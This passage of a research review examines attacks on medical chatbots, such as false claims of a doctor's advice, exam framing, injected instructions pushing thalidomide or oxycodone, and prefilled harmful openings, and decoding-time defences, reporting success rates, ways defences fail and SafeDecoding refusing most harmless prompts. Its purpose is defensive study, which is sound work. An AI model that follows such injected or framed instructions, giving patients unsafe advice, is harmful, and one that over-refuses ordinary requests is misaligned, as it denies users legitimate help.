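On the drug questions, the claimed doctor lowered the success rate from 87% to 51%, which complicates the sycophancy explanation. Buskila explains the drop by saying that a request for agreement invites the model to push back. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring. For a plain question, the judge counted any definite verdict as compliance, including "not safe". For the claimed-doctor form, the judge's instructions focused on whether the model endorsed the doctor's advice, so a firm contradiction may not have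 counted.

A real patient could make the same claim honestly, perhaps because they spoke to a doctor before their symptoms got worse or misunderstood what the doctor said. A filter that looks for attempts to override instructions would not help, whether the claim is true or false. Buskila points out that it would block the forms that barely worked and let through the two most successful ones, which read like ordinary requests.

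### Three judges that often disagreed

Buskila also had two other programs label the replies. One searched for fixed text patterns, such as a number followed by a dose unit. The other, a language inference model, estimated whether the reply implied that the assistant had given the prohibited advice. All three judges chose the same label for only 36.1% of replies.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

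> κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, averaged over all pairs of judges and all replies. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges had assigned labels at random, with each label keeping its overall frequency. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Buskila's judges had a kappa of 0.26. If pairs agreed 40% of the time by chance (an invented figure), that kappa would mean observed agreement of about 56%.

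The choice of judge had a large effect on the success rates, which cover all five behaviours here:

| Way of asking | Language model | Text patterns | Inference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| Demand for an answer | 32.1% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Order to disregard its knowledge | 32.7% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Repeated question | 37.3% | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| Claimed doctor's advice | 43.7% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
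| Claimed exam question | 53.1% | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The choice of judge changed the ranking of the framings as well as the absolute rates, although Buskila argues that it affects only the rates. The exam framing was fairly stable, ranking first or second with every judge, but the claimed-doctor framing ranked first with the inference model and last with the text patterns, below even the plain question. Buskila warns that the pattern judge can mistake a quotation of the doctor's advice for an endorsement, but that error would raise the claimed-doctor rate, so it cannot explain the low rate.

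The emergency result therefore depends heavily on gpt-oss-20b's labels. Judging errors could explain it only if most of the 38 successes were mislabeled and few comparable errors occurred under the other framings. That is unlikely but possible, because the claimed-doctor framing is the only one in which a reply might discuss a doctor's advice to stay home without clearly accepting or rejecting it. A clinician could settle this by reading the 42 replies.

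Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. In a separate study of emergency advice, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used two language models as judges to sort chatbots' free-text replies by urgency. The judges disagreed on 11.5% of the replies. A physician then reviewed 24 replies, chosen to include many hard ones. On the 15 that needed a second look, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the chatbot had recommended, but the physician's own advice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 cases. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about the right medical advice, which a better judge of text would not resolve.

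### What the result leaves open

MedGemma-4B may be easier to attack because it is a small model and a medical one. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of health models, found that proprietary models refused medical jailbreaks most often, while medical and small open models resisted only moderately. The 25% rate on MedGemma is therefore a poor estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. It may even be too low for MedGemma, because Buskila's imagined user sends one message and doesn't retry after a refusal.

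All the questions in the study called for a refusal or a redirection to a clinician, so the results do not include an over-refusal rate. Buskila recommends adding safety classifiers, answers that cite retrieved sources, and refusal rules that still apply when the user claims authority. These suggestions are reasonable, but the study did not test any defences, so it provides no evidence of how well they would work.

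### When someone else alters the conversation

In Buskila's study, the user tries to mislead the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) examines an attacker who comes between an honest patient and the model. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the chatbot to recommend an unsafe treatment, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy or the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache. None of the attacks aimed to keep a patient away from emergency care.

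The main experiment used three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each simulated conversation had six turns, and the researchers inserted hidden instructions at the third, when the patient asked for treatment. Some of these instructions adapted the harmful recommendation to the patient's circumstances, while others supplied invented research or guidelines to support it. The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with the hidden instructions and three times without them, for 108 conversations of each kind.

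The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with the injection and in 4 of 108 (3.7%) without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it in every attacked conversation, while Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models maintained the recommendation in 75 of the attacked conversations.

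The 94.4% success rate covers scenarios with very different potential harms. Five of the 12 scenarios promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and all 45 of those attacks succeeded. Without them, the rate is still 57 of 63, or about 90%, so the models were not much more resistant when the drugs were more dangerous.

Lee and colleagues then tested the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using code that altered the patient's first message before it left the browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack. These results show that this kind of attack can work on much more capable models than MedGemma, though five attempts per model on one scenario are too few to establish a precise rate.

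These rates are not directly comparable with Buskila's 25%, because the models, the forbidden advice and the attacks all differ. The injected text could also be far more elaborate than a patient's one-sentence claim about a doctor, and, as in other prompt injections, the patient would not see it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the main defence should be preventing the injection, because the resulting recommendations look too much like normal advice to filter out afterwards. This argument is more convincing for ginseng than for thalidomide, because a check on the reply could block any recommendation of thalidomide to a pregnant patient, whatever evidence appeared in the prompt. Neither approach would be enough if the attacker controls the patient's browser, since the same malicious code could presumably rewrite the answer on the screen.

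### Emergencies that chatbots miss without an attack

Lee's control conversations show how rarely the unsafe recommendations appeared without interference. Emergency advice needs the same comparison, because unsafe answers may be much more common there even without interference. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and comments from friends or family. The chatbot had to recommend staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

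Four of the descriptions were clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health underestimated their urgency in 33 of 64 replies (51.6%), recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These descriptions covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other 5 came from the 32 replies about ketoacidosis (16%). ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a further 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

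Buskila's emergency questions named the danger openly, which probably makes them more like the stroke cases than the asthma ones. MedGemma's 2% failure rate on plain questions is therefore believable, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles emergencies that are harder to recognise. The model might fail much more often on ambiguous asthma cases even without an attack, and researchers would then have to subtract that failure rate to measure an attack's effect.

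Comments from friends or family, some reassuring and some alarming, also affected ChatGPT Health in borderline cases, where physicians accepted two levels of urgency. The comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but had no significant effect in clear cases. Buskila found a large effect on emergencies that were presumably clear, but used a smaller model and advice attributed to a doctor instead of a friend.

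The service's crisis warnings were also inconsistent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering help appeared in all 16 replies when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the description also included normal test results.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues dispute the 51.6% figure. They gave six other models the four emergency descriptions without the 16 variations. In the original multiple-choice format, the models under-rated 17% of the emergencies. When the same cases were written in a patient's own words, the models under-rated 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

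All the low ratings in the free-text test were for advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these replies told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. The reviewing physician considered the two sampled replies of this kind safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case was an emergency. Ramaswamy's three physicians had agreed closely (kappa 0.90), so this is partly a disagreement among doctors. The disagreement makes 51.6% hard to defend as a general error rate, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health triages accurately, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it.

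Some of the errors may reflect how a model weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital visit. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the probability of an emergency is p, sending the patient to hospital makes sense when p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 9% if a missed emergency is ten times as bad.

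ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and sent only about 10% of other patients to hospital, as if its threshold for referral were high. Ramaswamy's team had recorded GPT-5-mini as the model behind the service. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They could not reproduce the full service, because its system prompt and safeguards are not public, and the model's implied threshold did not explain all the errors. Still, any test of guidance on emergency advice should include this instruction for comparison, because it is simple and made a large difference.

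Newer chatbots still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-rated 8 and Grok 4.1 under-rated 11. Results were better in urology, where the six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care. Because the baseline error rate depends on the condition, a test should run the same cases with and without the attack on the same model.

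### Steering a model towards recognising emergencies

There is no known test of decoding-time guidance against attacks on emergency advice. The closest experiment, reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), involved no attacker. It tried to correct models' failures to recognize dangers in 400 patient messages by changing the models' activations during generation. Doctors had identified 144 messages as hazardous. These included heart and obstetric emergencies, but also drug interactions and privacy problems.

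One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected 65 of the 144 hazards in its replies. Yet a simple classifier trained on its activations could rank a hazardous message above a harmless one about 98% of the time. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 4B, from the model family Google used to build MedGemma. The model's activations clearly indicated whether a case was an emergency while it processed the patient's description, but less clearly when it chose a multiple-choice answer. The model may therefore already contain the information guidance would need, although neither study checked whether that information is still present when the prompt includes a false claim about a doctor.

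Using that information proved difficult. Basu and colleagues' most successful method calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for detected and missed hazards, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote its reply. At high strength, Qwen detected 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously detected, raising the total detected to 80. At a tenth of that strength, it gained 5 detections and lost 5, no better than when a random direction was added. A second method, which amplified internal features associated with hazards, had no effect on any reply.

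Even the gain of 15 may be too high, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless messages, and steering could have caused false alarms on some of them. The keyword-based scoring missed many suitable warnings, too. With a better version of the scoring, Qwen's detection rate before steering rose from 45% to 73%, which would leave only about 39 real misses to correct.

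## Steering the first words of a reply: SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding is an early form of decoding-time guidance that changes only the first two tokens of a reply. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the observation that when a jailbreak made the open chatbot Vicuna begin with "Sure", words that could begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I", were still among its most probable first tokens. The attack had reordered the candidates without removing the safe ones, so favouring those tokens at the very start might be enough to bring back the refusal. *TrajGuard* (2026), a later defence, lists SafeDecoding first among methods that use a safety-trained model to reweight the candidate tokens.

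### A safer copy of the model

The push comes from a second copy of the chatbot, which Xu and colleagues train to refuse. They start with 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and have the original model answer each one twice. GPT-4 picks out the answers that clearly refuse, which leaves at most 72 examples, and training the copy on them takes less than a minute. They use the model's own refusals because a copy trained on text from another source might favour quite different opening tokens, and combining its token probabilities with the original's could then produce nonsense.

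When a user sends a message, both models compute probabilities for the next token. The program takes the k most probable tokens from each and keeps those that appear in both lists, raising k until at least five remain. Each remaining token y then gets a new value:

> new value of y = p(y) + α × (q(y) − p(y))

Here p is the original model's probability, q is the safer copy's, and α sets the strength. The result equals p at α = 0 and q at α = 1. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which triples every difference between the two models and so moves the result well past q.

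Suppose the safer copy in the emergency example gives "Stay" 0.20, "Call" 0.60 and "I" 0.20, where the original gave 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The new values are −0.8 for "Stay", 1.4 for "Call" and 0.4 for "I". A probability cannot be negative, but the paper says only that it normalizes the values to add up to 1, which these already do. One fix is to set the negative value to zero and rescale the others, which gives "Call" 0.78 and "I" 0.22. Another is to treat the values as scores and apply the usual exponential formula, which gives "Call" 0.68 and "I" 0.25 but leaves "Stay" at 0.07.

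The choice of repair doesn't affect the paper's main results, which use greedy decoding and so pick "Call" in either case. But it matters a good deal under sampling. With α = 3, the first repair removes any token to which the copy gives less than two-thirds of its original probability, whereas the exponential rule described earlier never removes a token. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded somewhat more often under top-p sampling as p increased, and they attribute this to harmful tokens being sampled again. At least some of those tokens must therefore have kept a positive probability.

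The toy copy is also probably more useful than a real one would be. A model trained on 72 refusals learns to write "I cannot", so it would be likely to raise the probability of "I" more than that of "Call". A refusal is the right reply to someone who wants to build a weapon, but a person with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance. None of the 18 training categories covers medical advice.

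After two tokens, the program stops using the copy and the original model writes the rest. Xu and colleagues stop this early because guiding every token could make the chatbot overcautious and because running two models takes time. The copy's behaviour supports the first reason. It tended to refuse harmless requests too, so when used alone in place of Vicuna, it scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary instructions, compared with 6.70 for the original.

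### Six attacks on five models

The experiments used five open models with about seven billion weights each. One of them, Dolphin, is an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without the defence and then with it.

| Kind of attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix found by gradient search | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 98% → 18% | 90% → 8% | 96% → 24% |
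| Readable prompt evolved by genetic search | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 82% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 72% → 6% | 72% → 12% | 82% → 64% |
| Nested stories | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 96% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Semi-automatically written prompts | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 16% | 88% → 7% | 89% → 65% |
| Templates collected online | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 59% → 4% | 62% → 8% | 89% → 44% |

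The average success rate of the six attacks fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna but only from 92% to 56% on Dolphin. This fits the method, which amplifies refusals that are already among the model's likely replies. Dolphin refused so rarely that Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to refuse before they could collect any training examples. Three of the attack success rates for Dolphin with the defence (24%, 40% and 64%) come from prompts written for Llama 2, so attacks tailored to Dolphin might have succeeded more often.

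SafeDecoding compared well with six other defences, which included filters, reminders in the prompt and self-checks by the model. On Vicuna, the nested-story attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time against each of the six. On Llama 2, showing the model an example refusal before the user's message stopped all six attacks, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96. With SafeDecoding, Llama 2 scored 6.07, and Vicuna's score barely changed, at 6.63. The average time per token rose by just 3% on Llama 2 and 7% on Vicuna, because only two tokens in each reply need both models.

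None of the six attacks was designed against SafeDecoding. Three generated prompts separately for each model, and the others used existing templates or collections, but the paper reports no attempt to revise a prompt after the defence had blocked it. The results therefore describe a fixed set of attacks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may develop ways around their method. They suggest choosing α and the number of guided tokens at random, but leave this for later work.

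### A safe opening and a harmful ending

The judge behind these success rates counts an attack as a failure if the reply includes a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", whatever else it says. This favours a defence whose only effect is to put such phrases at the beginning. The judge would also count "I am sorry to hear that. Stay at home and rest" as a refusal.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and by this measure the defence looks weaker for some models. On Guanaco, the success rate of the nested-story attack fell from 100% to 2%, but the average harm score fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. On Dolphin, the same attack's harm score rose with the defence, from 3.04 to 3.60. The paper also reports that in 31 of 250 replies, the model first rejected a harmful request and then complied. Xu and colleagues call such cases rare, but 12% is a large share for a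 defence with reported success rates near zero, and the keyword judge would presumably have counted most of these replies as refusals.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why the opening has so much influence and why controlling it is not enough. Because the probability of a reply is a product, they split a harmful reply into two parts:

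> P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor while the second stays close to 1. Qi and colleagues found that this had largely happened in safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. On harmful answers, these models' probabilities differed from those of the originals without safety training far more over the first few tokens than later on. The likely cause is the training material. People who write example answers don't start explaining a burglary and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once gets almost no training in stopping halfway.

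To test the effect of the opening alone, the researchers gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 before any safety training, and it produced harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When they supplied the first few words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Guiding just two tokens can therefore prevent many harmful replies, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. SafeDecoding misses the kind of case in which the model begins with a refusal but then gives a harmful reply.

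The reverse experiment used the safety-trained Llama 2, which normally refused almost everything. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. SafeDecoding doesn't address this second factor. If the first two tokens are harmless but don't commit the reply to anything ("I understand", for example), the original model writes the rest with the attacker's prompt still in its context.

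One response is to train the model to recover after it starts a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, along with ordinary answers to preserve its usefulness. For attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the training cut the success rate from 57.0% to 4.5%. It helped less against a suffix found by gradient search, which still succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a later training method suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th positions 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models.

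Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that starting the reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma 2 trained to recover using Qi and colleagues' method refused only 47% to 61% of requests after 500 tokens, depending on the test set. The original Gemma 2 hardly refused at all, so the training helped a lot, but it seems mainly to postpone the failure.

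SafeDecoding steers the first words of a reply, whereas other methods check the reply as the model writes it and stop it if it turns harmful. Zhang and colleagues' program periodically inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which often leads the model to refuse. A faster version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at that marker. On Gemma 2, it caught at least 99.7% of the harmful continuations after 500 tokens and wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found that checks during generation separated harmful from harmless replies better than a check on the finished text.

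### Contrasting a safe prompt with a harmful one

Guidance can also continue through the whole reply if it doesn't need a second model that refuses too much. Contrastive decoding, first developed to improve text quality, subtracts a weaker model's scores from a stronger one's, so tokens that score high only in the stronger model gain on tokens that score high in both. A later variant, Instructive Decoding, contrasts a single model's scores under a good instruction and a bad one. ROSE applied this to safety with a handwritten system prompt that asks for harmful behaviour, and *TERM* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. Contrast can also be used to reduce over-refusal. Self-CD, which *TERM* also includes, does this by comparing the model's output with and without an emphasis on safety.

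Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, replaced the handwritten prompts with trained ones. They had ChatGPT write 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions and collected three answers to each. On these they trained two system prompts, one to make the model refuse harmful requests and the other to make it comply with everything. Both consist of numbers fed directly into the model instead of words, and training takes less than three minutes per model. At each token, the program combines the scores under the two prompts:

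> final score = score under the safe prompt − α × score under the harmful prompt

In terms of probabilities, this divides each token's probability under the safe prompt by its probability under the harmful prompt raised to the power α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. As an invented example, suppose the safe prompt gives "Stay" 0.50, "Call" 0.35 and "I" 0.15, and the harmful prompt gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, "Stay" falls to 0.19, while "Call" rises to 0.57 and "I" to 0.24.

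The method depends on a difference between the two sets of probabilities. If an attack overwhelmed both prompts, so that each gave the original 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the calculation would take the square root of each probability and rescale. "Stay" would drop to 0.52, the same result as raising the temperature to 2, and greedy decoding would still choose it.

Zhao and colleagues ran seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five test sets. ChatGPT judged 71.4% of replies harmless when the models had an ordinary safe system prompt. The better of two versions of Instructive Decoding raised this to 85.4%, and the trained prompts raised it to 92.4%. The trained safe and harmful prompts both helped. On AdvBench, an uncensored Llama 2 gave harmless replies 52% of the time with a handwritten safe prompt alone, 82% when the program also subtracted the trained harmful prompt, and 96% with both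 trained prompts. Subtracting the harmful prompt without any safe prompt left only 18% of replies harmless, so the subtraction needs a safe prompt to work.

These were mostly plain harmful requests. The only test against attacks used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and two fixed jailbreak prompts. The defence cut the success rate of a role-play prompt from 78% to 23%, and that of a prompt forbidding the usual words of refusal from 41% to 2%. These rates cover only requests that the model had handled safely before the attack. Results from two prompts on one model are weak evidence that the defence resists jailbreaks in general.

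Zhao and colleagues describe SafeDecoding as related work but did not test it, because they compared their method only with others that need no extra model or training of the model's weights. Their results therefore don't show which of the two works better. Their method has the advantage of acting on every token, but the model has to process two inputs throughout the reply, whereas SafeDecoding needs a second set of probabilities only twice. Their method made ordinary answers only slightly worse on two of the three models checked, but Guanaco's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%.

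### Fixing the refusal in advance

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) compares its method with SafeDecoding. The paper's method decides whether the prompt looks dangerous before the reply begins, and it doesn't change the token probabilities. It pairs the user's prompt with "Sure" and then with "Sorry", and for each pair computes a gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. It then compares both gradients with reference gradients from known harmful prompts. If both are similar enough, it starts the reply with "Sorry, I can't" or a similar opening and lets the model continue.

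This is closer to an input filter with a prepared first line than to SafeDecoding's kind of guidance. According to the paper, the fixed opening guarantees a refusal at any temperature, but it guarantees only the opening words, and only for prompts the detector flags. Experiments by Qi and colleagues show that a model can still produce harmful output after such an opening, at least if it has had no safety training.

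Chiniya and colleagues used three sets of prompts: XSTest; the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench; and ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, 366 of them harmful and 4,717 harmless. The paper gives SafeDecoding's false refusal rate as 62.89% on ToxicChat and 45.11% on XSTest. These figures understate how often it refuses harmless prompts, because the precision and recall printed beside them imply that the paper divided the wrongly refused prompts by all prompts, including the harmful ones. The XSTest figure corresponds to 203 refusals of 250 harmless prompts, or 81%. The table below uses rates recalculated as a share of harmless prompts only.

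| | SafeDecoding | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Plain greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat: attack success | 7.4% | 27.3% | 32.3% |
| ToxicChat: harmless prompts refused | 68% | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| XSTest: attack success | 0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 81% | 6% | 46% |
| AdvBench: attack success | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.50% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that SafeDecoding preserves helpfulness, but they measured it on ordinary instructions, which give a chatbot little reason to refuse. The method appears to do badly on a harder test, harmless prompts that sound alarming. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and the plain-decoding figures for ToxicChat seem to rest on only about 300 prompts. On XSTest, the undefended models already refused nearly half the harmless prompts, and SafeDecoding increased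 that share.

Gradient-Controlled Decoding has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It rarely refuses harmless prompts, although it did reject a question about how to kindly ask a roommate to move out, and it adds only 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token. But it let through more than a quarter of ToxicChat's harmful prompts, and on XSTest it let through more harmful prompts than plain greedy decoding did. According to the abstract, its attack success rate is lower than that of the strongest "decoding-only baseline". If SafeDecoding counts as one, the results contradict this, since SafeDecoding had a lower rate on two of the three sets and the same rate on the third.

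Even these results may overstate how well the detector works. The paper says in one place that its two thresholds come from 20 example prompts, and in another that they are the best points on curves drawn from ToxicChat and XSTest. If the second account is right, the researchers tuned the method on the same data they used to test it.

The paper cites its 0.19% on AdvBench, one successful attack in 520 prompts, as evidence of "strong robustness even under adaptive adversarial conditions". SafeDecoding did equally well, and plain greedy decoding differed by fewer than two prompts. AdvBench also contains no harmless requests, so it cannot measure over-refusal.

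More importantly, the test included no adaptive attacks. AdvBench is a fixed list of openly harmful requests that predates the defence, and Xu and colleagues used the same set to represent a naive attacker who asks directly. Chiniya and colleagues report no attempt to tailor prompts to the detector, and they acknowledge as a limitation that their fixed example prompts may not handle adaptive attacks.

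## Removing risky words by predicted outcome: value-filtered decoding

SafeDecoding favours words that tend to open a refusal, but only for the first two tokens of the reply. Other methods work throughout the reply and score each candidate word by the text it is likely to lead to.

### Searching ahead for a safe continuation

The most direct way to find out where a word leads is to write out what follows. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, take the few most probable tokens at each step and have the model continue from each one for a set number of tokens. A reward model, which is a smaller model trained on human ratings of replies, then scores each continuation. The program picks the token with the highest total:

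> total for y = log P(reply so far, including y) + λ × reward of the continuation from y

P is the model's own probability, and λ sets how much the reward counts. This search is slow. In a test on summaries, the researchers used five candidates and a lookahead of 32 tokens, so the model wrote up to 160 tokens to choose each one.

Huang and colleagues tested DeAL on HarmfulQ, a set of openly malicious questions, with the open model MPT-7B-instruct. Human annotators judged 43% of the undefended replies harmless. A safety instruction in the prompt raised this to 63%, and DeAL to 100%. Using the same reward model to choose among finished replies gave only 40%, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of finding a good candidate late in the process. This is some evidence for intervening before a reply is finished.

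In a repeat of the test, the attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. The undefended model gave harmless replies 17% of the time, and the safety instruction raised this to only 20%. With DeAL, 73% of replies were harmless.

The 73% is based on a lenient standard. DeAL had only five candidates to choose from at each step, and the researchers could not find completely harmless continuations among them, so they asked the annotators to count a reply as harmful only if it contained directly harmful information that someone could use. For example, DeAL answered a question about identity theft by recommending a visit to a bank and a talk with the manager. That reply doesn't refuse the question, but it gives a thief nothing useful. Nearly every rate in the paper's safety tests is also a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests samples of about 30 prompts. Huang and colleagues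 call the test a preliminary investigation against a weak threat model.

### Learning to predict the outcome

A value function learns to estimate the chance that the finished reply will be safe, so continuations no longer need to be written out. To train one, Einbinder and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets and had a chatbot answer each prompt 16 or 24 times, giving 80,000 or 120,000 replies per dataset. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled each complete reply safe or unsafe.

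The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict that label from the chatbot's activations at every token. Every token in a reply has the finished reply's label, so an opening that led to a safe reply in some samples and an unsafe one in others appears in training with both labels. The network's best prediction for that opening is the share of those samples that ended safely. The training gave unsafe replies more weight because they were the minority, and it penalised estimates that changed sharply between neighbouring tokens.

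To score a candidate, the program runs the chatbot with that candidate added and reads the activations. The chatbot has to do this anyway for any word it keeps, so most of the extra computation comes from the candidates it rejects.

### Filtering instead of reweighting

Einbinder and colleagues use the estimates to set a minimum. If V is the predicted chance of a safe reply after the candidate y, and c is the cut-off, then:

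> new probability of y = old probability of y / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 if V < c

Z is the total probability of the words that pass, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the emergency example, suppose the predicted chance of a safe reply is 0.10 after "Stay", 0.95 after "Call" and 0.80 after "I". A cut-off of 0.5 removes "Stay". The remaining words had a combined probability of 0.30, so dividing by 0.30 raises "Call" from 0.20 to about 0.67 and "I" from 0.10 to about 0.33. The last column shows the probabilities under the exponential rule, which reweights every word, for the same values.

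| First word | Predicted chance of a safe reply | Original | Filter, c = 0.5 | Reweighting, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Call | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| I | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Reweighting leaves "Stay" with a 17% chance, whereas the filter removes it. The filter also keeps "Call" exactly twice as likely as "I", as in the original model, while reweighting makes it about three times as likely.

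Both the filter and reweighting give the distribution closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that meets a condition on value. The filter requires every word to have a value of at least c, while reweighting requires only the average value to be at least c, so it can keep words that fall below c. In the example, reweighting reaches an average of 0.5 at a strength of about 1.04, and the chatbot still opens with "Stay" half the time.

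Filtering and reweighting also differ on harmless questions. Suppose the user has a head cold and the values are 0.80 for "Stay", 0.95 for "Call" and 0.90 for "I". All three words pass the filter, so their probabilities don't change. Reweighting at a strength of 3 lowers the probability of "Stay" from 0.70 to 0.61 and raises that of "Call" from 0.20 to 0.27, which sends more people with colds to hospital. Einbinder and colleagues designed the filter mainly to avoid such unnecessary interventions, in which guidance alters a reply that was already safe.

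### When no candidate passes

Scoring all the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary at every step would take too long, so the program draws one token from the chatbot's ordinary probabilities and keeps it if its value reaches the cut-off. Otherwise it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none of the 40 passes, it uses the one with the highest value.

The researchers report that this fallback occurred in no more than 10% of cases, except at the most aggressive setting on one dataset, where it occurred in 68%. Varying the number of draws from 10 to 80 had no clear effect on safety or helpfulness.

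A strong attack could make the fallback much more common. If "Stay" has a probability of 0.70, the chance of drawing it 40 times in a row is less than one in a million. But if an attack raises that probability to 0.99, all 40 draws will be "Stay" about two times in three, and the program will write "Stay" even though the value function has correctly marked it as dangerous. The filter can choose only among words drawn from the chatbot, much as SafeDecoding works only if refusals are among the likely replies.

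### What α sets, and what the guarantee covers

Operators choose α, the share of safe replies they are willing to let the filter alter, and a calibration procedure then finds the cut-off c.

For calibration, Einbinder and colleagues had the chatbot answer another 1,000 prompts without guidance and kept only the safe replies. They recorded the lowest value each reply reached at any token, since a single value below the cut-off triggers the filter. The procedure then picks the highest cut-off that would trigger the filter on few enough of these replies. With 860 safe replies and α = 0.25, for example, the limit is 214.

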